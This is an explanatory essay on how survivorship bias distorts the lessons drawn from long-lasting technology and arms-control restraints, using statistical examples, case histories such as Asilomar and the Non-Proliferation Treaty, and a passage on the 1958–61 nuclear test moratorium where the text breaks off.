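# Survivorship bias in the lessons drawn from long-lasting technology restraints

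## What counts as a lasting technology restraint, and what is survivorship bias?

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that lasted and treating them as typical of all the cases that began. People who ask whether the world could hold back a dangerous technology for decades, recently artificial intelligence in particular, tend to look for precedents among agreements that still hold. They pay less attention to agreements that broke down or that states never signed. They can then mistake whatever the surviving agreements have in common for the reason those agreements lasted.

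A technology restraint is a decision, by one actor or by agreement among several, not to develop, build, test, deploy or use a technology that is within reach or believed to be. A state that gives up something it could never have built has not shown restraint, though it can be hard to judge afterwards whether it could have built it. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, warns in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that later observers often assume an abandoned technology was never viable, even when people dropped it because of its risks. Maas defines restraint more narrowly, as a decision to hold back indefinitely. This excludes moratoriums, which are temporary halts that the parties often declare separately and without a treaty.

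### Kinds of restraint

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of attempts to control weapons from antiquity to the present, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) sort restraints by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. The same scheme works for civilian technology if research is added as an earlier stage. Molecular biologists limited research in 1974, when they postponed certain gene-splicing experiments. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 limited testing but not design or ownership. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its members to possess chemical weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed battleships and aircraft carriers but capped their quantity. Other restraints limit how weapons are used in war. Most armies still follow the Hague declaration of 1899 against expanding bullets, although hunters and police forces may lawfully use them.

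The decision can take different forms, whatever its content. The United States acted unilaterally in 1972 when it renounced the hostile use of environmental modification, such as altering the weather as a weapon. Restraint can also be tacit. The United States and the Soviet Union both demonstrated anti-satellite weapons, and both cancelled their programmes in the 1980s without any agreement. The 1971 Seabed Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, is a restraint by treaty. Informal arrangements fall between tacit understandings and treaties. Members of the Australia Group, for example, have coordinated their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons since 1985 with no legal duty to do so. One form can also lead to another, as when the American renunciation led to an international convention five years later.

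### The restraints that people usually cite

A survivor is a restraint still in force, and broadly obeyed, at the date when someone studies it. Six come up again and again:

- The Antarctic Treaty (1959) closes Antarctica to military activity such as bases and weapons tests.
- The Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.
- The Outer Space Treaty (1967) forbids weapons of mass destruction in orbit and any weapon on the Moon.
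- The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons.
- The protocol on blinding lasers (1995) bans the use of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently.
- Human reproductive cloning has no binding worldwide treaty against it, but many countries prohibit it and nobody has verifiably produced a cloned child.

In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth rated the Antarctic, outer space and laser bans "successful". They gave a weaker rating, success with some exceptions, to the restraints on biological weapons and to the test ban together with later limits on nuclear testing.

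Five of the six are treaties among many states, so the list covers only some of the successes. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay collects a much longer set of candidates, many of them decisions that a single government made on its own. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. Maas argues that people remember the failures of arms control vividly and forget the weapons that nobody built, and so underestimate how often restraint happens. If that is right, a fuller record might show that restraint is more common than it looks and still overturn the usual account of what makes it last. These are separate questions, and a poor sample can distort their answers in different directions.

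### Wald and the returning aircraft

The standard example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American bombers returned from missions with most of their bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, and officers proposed to armour the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told them to armour the engines, because the planes hit in the engines had not come back.

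The evidence for this scene is thin. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman traced it to two vague passages in a memoir by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, neither of which mentions Wald, and to eight memoranda that Wald wrote during the war. The Center for Naval Analyses, now called CNA, published the memoranda as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. According to CNA, analysts used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

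The memoranda consist of equations and worked examples with hypothetical data. They record no quarrel with officers and contain no advice to armour the engines of any actual aircraft. Wald comes closest at the end of the last memorandum, where he remarks that such results can guide where to place armour and help predict losses. Casselman later added a postscript after learning that Wallis had written about the matter more explicitly. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts where returning planes showed the most hits, and that Wald reasoned from the missing planes. This part of the story therefore rests on a colleague's recollection, printed more than thirty years after the war.

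The reasoning itself is all there in the fifth memorandum. Wald imagines a mission of 400 planes, of which 359 return carrying 202 hits between them. The engines make up 26.9% of the plane's exposed area but show only 19.3% of the hits. The fuselage makes up 34.6% of the area and shows 38.6%. From the numbers of planes that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, Wald first estimates that a plane survives any single hit with probability *q* = 0.85. The chance of surviving a hit on part *i* is then

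*q*(*i*) = [*δ*(*i*) / *γ*(*i*)] × *q*

where *δ*(*i*) is the share of the hits on returning planes that fall on part *i*, and *γ*(*i*) is the chance that a hit lands on that part in the first place. For the engines this gives (0.193 / 0.269) × 0.85, or 0.61, so a hit on an engine brings the plane down 39% of the time. For the fuselage the figure is 5%.

*γ* cannot be estimated from the returning planes alone. Wald gives an extreme example in which a plane has two areas and every hit on the returning aircraft is in one of them. The enemy may never have hit the other area, or every hit there may have been fatal, and the returning planes would look the same either way. Wald's solution was to use outside information, either the known spread of enemy gunfire or trials with dummy bullets.

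Anyone who studies only surviving restraints is like an engineer who examines only the returning planes, but is worse off in one respect. Wald knew how many planes had set out, while nobody has a complete list of the restraints that governments and scientists have attempted, let alone those they might have attempted.

### The argument under test

People usually draw lessons from long-lasting restraints by finding a feature those restraints had and concluding that a new restraint should have it too. That conclusion can be wrong even if the lasting restraints did have the feature, because restraints that collapsed may have had it just as often.

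The Hague conference of 1899 shows how survivorship bias happens. The delegates banned three new weapons: shells that spread asphyxiating gas, explosives dropped from balloons, and expanding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth, who study failures alongside successes, recount that only the ban on expanding bullets kept its weapon off the battlefield. A researcher who knew only that case might credit the ban's success to its status as binding law, its outright prohibition of use, or its aim of sparing soldiers needless suffering. The ban on gas shells had all three traits and failed in the First World War. Three cases are too few to show why the bullet ban held, but they do show that a trait of one survivor explains little by itself. A new restraint needs to copy a separating feature, one markedly more common among survivors than among failures, and finding such a feature requires looking at both.

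### How restraints end

That comparison depends on which restraints count as failures. A restraint collapses when it ends even though at least one party wanted it to continue, and many restraints end in other ways.

| How the restraint ends | Example | Does it count as failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned end | The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75 | No |
| Replacement | The 2002 Moscow Treaty on US and Russian warheads, superseded by New START in 2011 | No, if the successor restrains as much |
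| Expiry | The naval limits that lapsed in 1936 | Yes, if a party wanted to renew |
| Open withdrawal | The US exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 | Yes, if another party wanted to stay |
| Secret violation | The hidden Soviet programme under the Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, in behaviour, though the treaty stands |
| Collapse in war | The rules on submarine attacks, in both world wars | Yes |

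Expiry is easy to misclassify because a treaty that ends on its due date has ended according to its terms. Japan chose to let the naval limits lapse, while Britain, France and the United States went on to negotiate new ones among themselves. The expiry counts as a collapse because those three countries wanted limits to continue.

Counting treaties can hide what is lost when one replaces another. According to *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), the Congressional Research Service's catalogue of agreements for the US Congress, the 1993 US–Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, START II, never entered into force, and a less detailed agreement replaced it in 2002.

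The party that withdraws from a restraint is not always the one that broke it. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after spending years trying to bring Russia back into compliance.

The submarine rules show how war can undo a restraint that held in peacetime. Under traditional maritime law, a warship had to warn a merchant vessel before sinking it and see the crew to safety. German submarines mostly complied at the start of the First World War. But surfacing to give warning left them extremely vulnerable, and Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains that they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. By 1917 Germany was sinking ships without warning as declared policy. States reaffirmed the old rules in 1930 and 1936. Germany ordered its submarines to obey them on the day Britain declared war in 1939, then loosened the order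 within weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Years of peacetime compliance were very weak evidence that the rules would survive a war, because a limit on wartime conduct is easy to obey in peacetime.

### A restraint that ended by design

The recombinant DNA moratorium neither lasted nor collapsed. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group of scientists, including James Watson and David Baltimore, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They were worried about new methods for joining DNA from different organisms. In a letter that *Science* published that July, they asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers'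 Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed.

About 150 scientists from several countries attended the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), their published statement, reports that they were particularly concerned with whether the pause should end. They decided that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

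The halt lasted about seven months and served its purpose. A study that counted every ended restraint as a failure would misclassify it, and a study limited to restraints still in force would omit it. However, it is weak evidence about whether a restraint can last for decades. Researchers who expect a decision within a year have little to gain by defying a halt, and nobody learned how many would have complied for twenty years.

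### Lasting until when, and by what measure

Whether a restraint has lasted depends partly on when someone asks. A historian writing in 1913 could have listed the Hague ban on gas shells as a fourteen-year success. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was still in force in 2000, after 28 years, but ended in 2002. In October 2022, Scharre and Lamberth rated the series of US–Russian limits on nuclear arsenals, which ran from 1972 to New START, as successful. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation in New START. Their verdict was reasonable at the time, but a study one year later would have had to qualify it. They also call the Tokugawa shogunate's restrictions on firearms in Japan a success because they held for some 250 years, although they ended in the nineteenth century. That is a fair judgement of what the restrictions achieved, but it is a different test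 from whether a restraint is still in force.

The answer also depends on whether a study measures legal commitments or behaviour. Scharre and Lamberth measure behaviour, counting arms control as successful when states hold back in what they develop, build, deploy or use. The two measures often give different results. The submarine rules of 1936 were still law during the Second World War, so a count of treaties in force would include them even though all sides were breaking them. The United States never joined the 1899 declaration on expanding bullets, yet its forces generally don't use them outside narrow cases such as hostage rescue. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, so a count of treaties in force would leave out the halt in nuclear testing, which most nuclear powers have observed.

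Actual behaviour is a better measure of whether a dangerous technology stayed unused than whether a restraint remained formally in force. But behaviour is harder to observe, and using it requires judging how many breaches a restraint can have and still count as lasting. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force without interruption since 1975, yet the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. For years, outsiders could not say with confidence whether the Soviet Union was complying.

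## How does the choice of cases distort the lessons?

A researcher who defines lasting carefully can still draw the wrong lesson by choosing the wrong cases. Studying only the restraints that lasted shows what share of them had some feature *F*, such as inspections, which is P(*F* | lasted). Someone designing a new restraint needs to know P(lasted | *F*), the share of restraints with that feature that went on to last.

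### The same survivors in different worlds

Studying only the restraints that lasted can make a feature seem more useful than it was. Suppose governments have tried 40 restraints, of which 10 lasted and 30 failed, and 9 of the 10 that lasted had inspections. This is evidence that inspections help restraints last only if a smaller share of the 30 failures had them.

| Failures that had inspections | Inspected restraints that lasted | Uninspected restraints that lasted |
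|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 9 of 36 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 10 of 30 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| 30 of 30 | 9 of 39 (23%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Of the 40 restraints, 10 lasted, and 9 of those 10 had inspections. If 27 of the 30 failures also had inspections, then 25% of inspected restraints lasted, the same share as for all 40, so inspections made no difference. If only 10 of the failures had them, inspected restraints lasted almost ten times as often as the others. If all 30 had them, inspected restraints did slightly worse than average. The 10 survivors are the same in all three scenarios, so studying them further would not show which scenario is true.

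Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, shows what is missing. In terms of odds it reads:

P(lasted | *F*) / P(failed | *F*) = [P(*F* | lasted) / P(*F* | failed)] × [P(lasted) / P(failed)]

The survivors give only P(*F* | lasted), here 0.9. Dividing it by the share of failures with the feature shows whether the feature is more common among survivors. If 10 of the 30 failures were inspected, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.33, or 2.7. Multiplying that by the overall odds of lasting, 10 to 30, gives odds of 0.9 to 1 that an inspected restraint lasts, which is the 47% in the table.

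A researcher can estimate the ratio from a fair sample of failures, but the overall odds are harder to estimate. If there were 300 failures, with a third of them inspected as before, inspected restraints would have lasted 8% of the time and uninspected ones 0.5%. Inspections would still help a great deal, but a new restraint would probably fail with or without them. Without a full list of attempts, researchers can be more confident about which features help than about how likely a restraint is to last.

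### Selection on the outcome

Political scientists call this selection on the dependent variable, or selection on the outcome. It means choosing cases because they share the result to be explained, so nothing in the sample can vary with that result. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how this had affected several influential theories.

Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept tight control over workers, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps a poor country to grow. Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where unions were illegal or under complete government control, or violence against workers was severe, and compared the scores with growth in output per person between 1960 and 1982. The five countries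 did combine repression with growth, but in the wider sample slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often, and repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth. Geddes acknowledged that a test with two variables could not disprove the theory, but the test removed the support that the five successes had seemed to provide.

Researchers can select cases by their outcome without meaning to. When Geddes looked only at East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. But East Asian economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region came close to choosing for growth. Similarly, a researcher studying restraints who starts from the arms control treaties in a current handbook, or from the examples other writers cite, will mostly end up with restraints that survived.

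Geddes also warned that relationships among the selected cases may not hold elsewhere. Survivorship can even create a relationship where none existed. Imagine 100 restraints, half of them easy to verify and half of them on weapons of little military use, with 25 restraints in each of the four combinations. Suppose the ones that last are those with at least one of these advantages. Among all 100, verification is easy for half the restraints on useful weapons and half the restraints on other weapons. Among the 75 survivors, it is easy for every restraint on a useful weapon but still for only half of the rest. A historian of the survivors might conclude that governments insist on verification when a weapon matters to them, although in this example they did not. Such distortions matter even to someone who does not want to generalise. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a review of the debate, raises this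 concern about case studies as a whole.

A study's end date can mislead in a similar way. Geddes gives the example of an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued from Chile's history that countries eventually learn to control inflation. Hirschman's figures ended in 1961, when inflation was 10%, down from 33% two years earlier. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of such learning. A list of successful restraints drawn up in a calm year carries the same risk.

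### What survivors alone can test

Geddes accepted that studies of cases with the same outcome can suggest causes and reveal anomalies, but held that they cannot test the theories they propose. In *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (2011), the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, Dion argued that this objection applies to sufficient conditions, which guarantee a result, but not to necessary conditions, without which the result cannot happen.

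Suppose someone claims that a restraint can last only if the parties can inspect each other's sites. Only a restraint that lasted without inspections could refute this claim, so the right test is to collect survivors and check each one, which Geddes's rule seems to forbid. The 1963 test ban refutes the claim, because it has lasted without any provision for on-site inspection.

Dion also worked out how many cases such a test needs. Start with even odds between two hypotheses. Either the condition is necessary, and every survivor has it, or it is not, and each survivor has it with some probability *a*. If a researcher checks *n* survivors and all of them have it, the probability that the condition is necessary becomes

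1 / (1 + *a*ⁿ)

When *a* is one half, one case raises the probability from 50% to 67%, four cases raise it to 94%, and a fifth takes it past the conventional 95% threshold. When *a* is 0.9, Dion's table lists 29 cases as needed to reach it, although 28 are enough under the formula.

The six restraints usually cited could therefore be strong evidence or hardly any. Suppose all six share a feature that half of survivors would have had even if it were unnecessary. The probability that the feature is necessary then rises to 98%, but it reaches only 65% if nine in ten would have had it. Many treaty features, such as a withdrawal clause, are common enough to fit the second case. The natural way to find out how common a feature is in general is to look at all restraints, including those that failed.

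Dion acknowledged other limits. Some necessary conditions are trivial, such as oxygen for presidential elections. Others are spurious, such as the graduation ceremonies that precede every presidential election but don't make it possible. A vague condition can fit any case. Dion's example was "domestic crisis", and an equivalent for restraints is "political will". The survivors must also be a fair sample. Someone who finds them by reading about verification will find survivors that had verification. A researcher who allows exceptions also needs many more cases. By Dion's calculation, it takes 52 to show that 95% of survivors have a feature when the alternative is that 90% do, and these discussions usually include only a handful.

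Even a necessary feature may not help much, because most restraints that have it may still fail. People who study only collapses may make the opposite mistake and dismiss a necessary feature because the failed restraints had it. Dion discusses the political scientist Richard Lebow, who examined 13 international crises in which one side tested another's commitment. In eight of them, the defender had met all four conditions that theorists considered necessary for deterrence, and deterrence still failed. Lebow counted this against the theory, but it shows only that the conditions are not sufficient. Similarly, the collapse of a restraint that had inspections shows that inspections do not guarantee success, but leaves open whether they help.

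To find out whether a feature helps restraints last, we have to compare restraints that lasted with ones that failed. The same need for comparison arose in a long debate over the causes of revolution. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and attributed them partly to foreign military threats. Geddes tested this in Latin American countries that met Skocpol's other conditions, counting a country as threatened if it lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory. Revolution followed within 20 years of only one of eight such defeats, in Bolivia, while Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a defeat.

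The seven defeats that no revolution followed refute the claim that a threat is sufficient for revolution. Mexico and Nicaragua refute the claim that it is necessary, unless a looser definition counts them as threatened, as Dion pointed out. But *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) found that Geddes's data support a third claim, that a threat makes revolution more likely. One of the eight defeats led to a revolution, compared with two revolutions in all the rest of those countries' independent history. Skocpol's three revolutions could not have shown this, and on that point the article agrees with Geddes. Claims that inspections or binding law help restraints last are usually also claims about likelihood.

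### Why old restraints look safer than new ones

The choice of cases also distorts forecasts of how long a restraint will last. A restraint's hazard rate is the chance that it ends within the next year, given that it is still in force. Suppose 100 restraints begin together. Fifty are fragile, with a hazard rate of 20%, and fifty are robust, with a rate of 1%, but nobody can tell which are which.

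| | At the start | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile restraints left | 50 | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Robust restraints left | 50 | 45.2 | 37.0 |
| Average chance of ending in the next year | 10.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

The average risk falls by a factor of ten because the fragile restraints have dropped out, even though no individual restraint has become safer. About 37 restraints remain after 30 years, nearly all of them robust, and each has a 74% chance of lasting another 30. A forecast for a new restraint based on these survivors would be far too optimistic, because a new restraint of unknown type has only a 37% chance of lasting 30 years.

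The survivors also don't show what the original mix was. If 90 of the 100 restraints had been fragile and 10 robust, seven or eight would remain after 30 years, and they would behave just like the 37 survivors. A new restraint from that mix would have about a 7.5% chance of lasting 30 years.

A given restraint may also become safer as it ages. Officials build careers around it, armies stop planning to use the weapon, and breaking an old restraint attracts more attention than breaking a new one. This would also make the average risk fall, so a falling average cannot show which explanation is right. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to group restraints by something observable at the outset, such as how much the parties wanted the technology, and check whether the risk still falls with age within each group.

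A list of all restraints in force on some date has a related bias toward long-lasting ones, since a restraint that runs for 50 years is in force on 25 times as many days as one that runs for two. Suppose states adopt two restraints every year, one lasting two years and one lasting 50. After 50 years, a snapshot on any date will contain two short restraints and 50 long ones. The adopted restraints last 26 years on average, while those in the snapshot last about 48. A snapshot can also miss brief restraints entirely. A historian who picked a random day from the 1970s would have roughly a 6% chance of finding the seven-month moratorium on gene-splicing experiments in force.

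### Restraints that states would have observed anyway

Comparing restraints that lasted with ones that failed removes much of this bias, but it cannot show that a restraint changed anyone's behaviour, because states choose which restraints to accept and may choose ones that require little of them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They were responding to scholars who had found that states generally obey treaties with little enforcement, and who concluded that future treaties would not need much either. They compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any harm. The board member attends 15 concerts in the district that made the cuts and 15 in a district that did not, and hears few wrong notes in either. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals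 may have switched to easier music.

A treaty's depth corresponds to the difficulty of the music. Downs and colleagues define depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To show how depth relates to enforcement, they model two countries that each charge a 100% tariff and could both gain by cutting it. Each is tempted to cheat, but the other can punish cheating by suspending the agreement for a time. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% cut. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. States that are unwilling to punish each other will therefore settle for shallow agreements and mostly keep them.

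The early nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union fit this account. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. The SALT II treaty of 1979 left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues contrast these agreements with the Washington Naval Treaty, which they call both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems.

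Downs and colleagues have weaker evidence for the agreements at the end of the Cold War, which eliminated whole classes of missile and cut strategic warheads by about 40% without strong enforcement provisions. They accept that such deep agreements exist, but suggest that these may have been shallower than they look, because the Soviet system was falling apart and would have slowed its weapons building anyway. That may well be true, but nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so a defender of the theory could explain away almost any deep agreement that held.

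If shallow restraints, which require governments to give up little, last longest, then weak enforcement will be common among the restraints that survive. Readers may infer that a restraint on a technology governments badly want could also work without enforcement.

Comparing members of a treaty with non-members does not solve the problem. If states sign only when certain conditions hold, as von Stein (2005) argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, members may behave better because of those conditions and not because of the treaty. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes several kinds of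 state that might join. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then held them back. In others, new leaders regretted their predecessors' decision to join but feared the alarm that expelling the inspectors would cause. Outsiders cannot reliably tell these states apart, because a government that wants the bomb has strong reason to hide it.

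In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to measure whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reduces proliferation. Of 13 statistical studies they reviewed, six had found less proliferation among members and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, then compared members with otherwise similar non-members. They estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members.

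That is nearly a sixfold difference, and it is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrained anyone. But researchers can match countries only on what they can measure, and they can't measure secret ambitions. According to CSIS, tests by Fuhrmann and Lupu suggest that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the result. Without a way to assign membership at random, researchers may never know for certain whether the treaty caused the difference.

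Selection and restraint can also operate together. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to von Stein, argues that a treaty can attract states already inclined to obey it and still constrain them later. This matters a great deal over decades because governments change, and a treaty that required no change from the leaders who signed it may greatly constrain their successors.

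### Surveys that count only endings

Other ways of choosing cases make restraint look weaker than it is. In *The Futility of Prohibition* (The Technium, 2006), the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology officially imposed by a nation, culture or religious group in the past 1,000 years. He found about 40. A few early ones lasted for centuries, including Ming China's ban on ships for long voyages and an Italian ban on silk reeling. Kelly plotted each ban's length against its starting year and found that bans have been getting shorter, which he attributed to the faster pace of technological change.

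By Kelly's own description the chart "includes only prohibitions that have concluded". Leaving out cases that have not yet ended is known as right truncation, and it makes recent cases look short-lived. A ban that began in 1996 could appear on a chart drawn in 2006 only if it had lasted ten years or less. Suppose that in every period a third of bans last 10 years, a third last 50 and a third last 150:

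| Year the ban began | Longest duration a 2006 chart could show | Average duration on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 406 years | 70 years |
| 1800 | 206 years | 70 years |
| 1900 | 106 years | 30 years |
| 1970 | 36 years | 10 years |

Bans in this example do not change over time, yet the chart shows their average duration falling from 70 years to 10. By 2006, the treaties on Antarctica, nuclear testing, outer space and biological weapons had each been in force for more than 30 years. Kelly's chart would have excluded them even if it had counted treaties as bans, because they had not ended.

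Kelly also concluded that bans merely postpone a technology. The chart can't support this, because Kelly had left out every ban that might have contradicted it. This is again selection on the outcome, except that the sample consists of bans that failed rather than bans that lasted.

Bans may really have become shorter, since technologies go out of date faster than they did in Ming China and there is little reason to keep a ban on an obsolete machine. To test this, a researcher would include bans that are still in force and record how long each has lasted so far. A ban that began in 1963 and was still in force in 2006 would be recorded as having lasted at least 43 years. The researcher could then compare old and recent bans at the same age, for example by finding what share of the bans in each group that reached their tenth year ended in that year.

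A medieval ban that lasted three years is less likely to have left a record than one that lasted three centuries, which would also make old bans look longer. Even for well-known cases, it is hard to establish how long the restraint lasted. Kelly says the Japanese restrictions on guns lasted a century, while Maas says 250 years.

### Technologies that nobody built

Kelly counted 40 official bans in a millennium and thought that remarkably few. Maas, in the Verfassungsblog essay, included a wider range of cases and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Maas argues that even this long list may omit many successes, because many decisions to hold back may have left no public record.

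The candidates on the list differ a good deal, and some did not involve a decision to hold back.

| Case | Maas's explanation | Was it a restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| The flying shuttle, absent from weaving until 1733 | Nobody had thought of it | No |
| Mechanised sawmills in England | Investors wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them | Doubtful, since no ban existed |
| Electric cars in the early 1900s | Buyers came to prefer petrol cars | No |
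| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Government policy | Yes |
| OGAS, an early Soviet computer network | A committee cancelled it | Yes, but danger was not Maas's stated reason |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Concern about risk, and cost | Partly |
| "Death dust", a radiological weapon | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned it | Unclear without knowing why |

A sceptic can object that states dropped many of these technologies because they would never have worked. Maas warns against assuming this after the fact. The warning is fair but only partly answers the objection, since the absence of a technology proves neither that nobody could have built it nor that states showed restraint.

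Evidence from other countries can sometimes show whether a state abandoned a weapon because it was impossible to build. Several states built nuclear weapons, so the bomb's impossibility cannot explain why others abandoned their programmes, though some of them might have struggled to build one. The Soviet Union's secret programme likewise shows that biological weapons were possible. Death dust is harder to judge, because the three rival powers that gave it up could all have had scruples or could all have found it to be a poor weapon. Only records of what officials believed at the time could show which explanation is right.

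Maas concedes much of the objection. Some restraints appear to have come from a belief, right or wrong, that the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something else, and others from political instability, infighting or diplomatic bargaining. Maas finds concern about risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure decisive in only a few cases. Still, those few show that technologies can be stopped for reasons other than technical failure.

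Maas also doubts that the record carries over easily to AI. States and firms seem to have held back on their own most readily when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas judged in 2022 that these features were missing or weaker in AI.

Even a weapon that could be built can be so useless that a state loses nothing by giving it up. The decision then requires no more restraint than a treaty that codifies existing plans. Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, which would have been too destructive for almost any military purpose, may be an example. Such a case is evidence that states will forgo weapons they have little use for, but it is almost no evidence about whether they will forgo weapons they want.

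These judgements can reverse a finding. In the invented example used earlier, 9 of 10 survivors and 10 of 30 failures had inspections, so inspected restraints lasted 47% of the time and the others 5%. Suppose historians then discover 20 forgotten technologies that governments quietly gave up, all without inspections. If all 20 count as lasting restraints, uninspected restraints lasted 51% of the time, slightly more often than inspected ones. If 15 of the 20 turn out to have been unworkable and are excluded, the rate for uninspected restraints falls to 23%, and inspections look valuable again.

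## Why did the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 collapse?

The 1963 test ban, one of the most often cited restraints that lasted, followed one that failed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The same three governments signed the test ban treaty 23 months later. Because the main parties and the technology had barely changed, we can learn more from comparing the two restraints than from studying the treaty alone.

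### How the halt began

By the mid-1950s nuclear testing worried people far from the test sites, because explosions in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout. In 1954 a 15-megaton American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of its crew. Burr and Montford's introduction to declassified American documents, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. President Dwight Eisenhower was interested in a halt to testing, partly because it would improve America's image, but the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

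At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its own tests. It had just finished a series and the United States was about to begin one, so the Soviets gave up little at first and put the Americans under pressure. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that scientists from both sides should study how to monitor a ban.

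This Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer. It considered air sampling, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals, and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or how the controlling body would decide whether a suspicious tremor called for an on-site inspection.

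On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations on a permanent ban, as long as the Soviet Union did not resume testing. The talks were to open in Geneva on 31 October. All three countries tested as much as they could in the remaining weeks, and the Soviet Union continued into early November.

In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (7 November 1958), Eisenhower said that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation under its offer. He nevertheless continued the American suspension "for the time being" and expected Britain to do the same. The Soviet Union then stopped testing as well. The American suspension was therefore a policy that the president had already said was optional.

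### From one year to no fixed term

In August 1959, with the first year nearly over, the United States extended its suspension to the end of December. Britain said it would not test while the talks remained useful, and the Soviet Union promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. The three governments again made these statements separately.

The American commitment lapsed four months later. In the *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), issued on 29 December, Eisenhower blamed Soviet experts for refusing to take the science of seismic detection seriously and announced that the moratorium would expire on 31 December. The United States would then consider itself free to test, but it promised to announce any resumption in advance. Its laboratories would continue weapons research and development. The United States held no nuclear tests for another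 20 months.

France, which had not agreed to stop testing, exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961.

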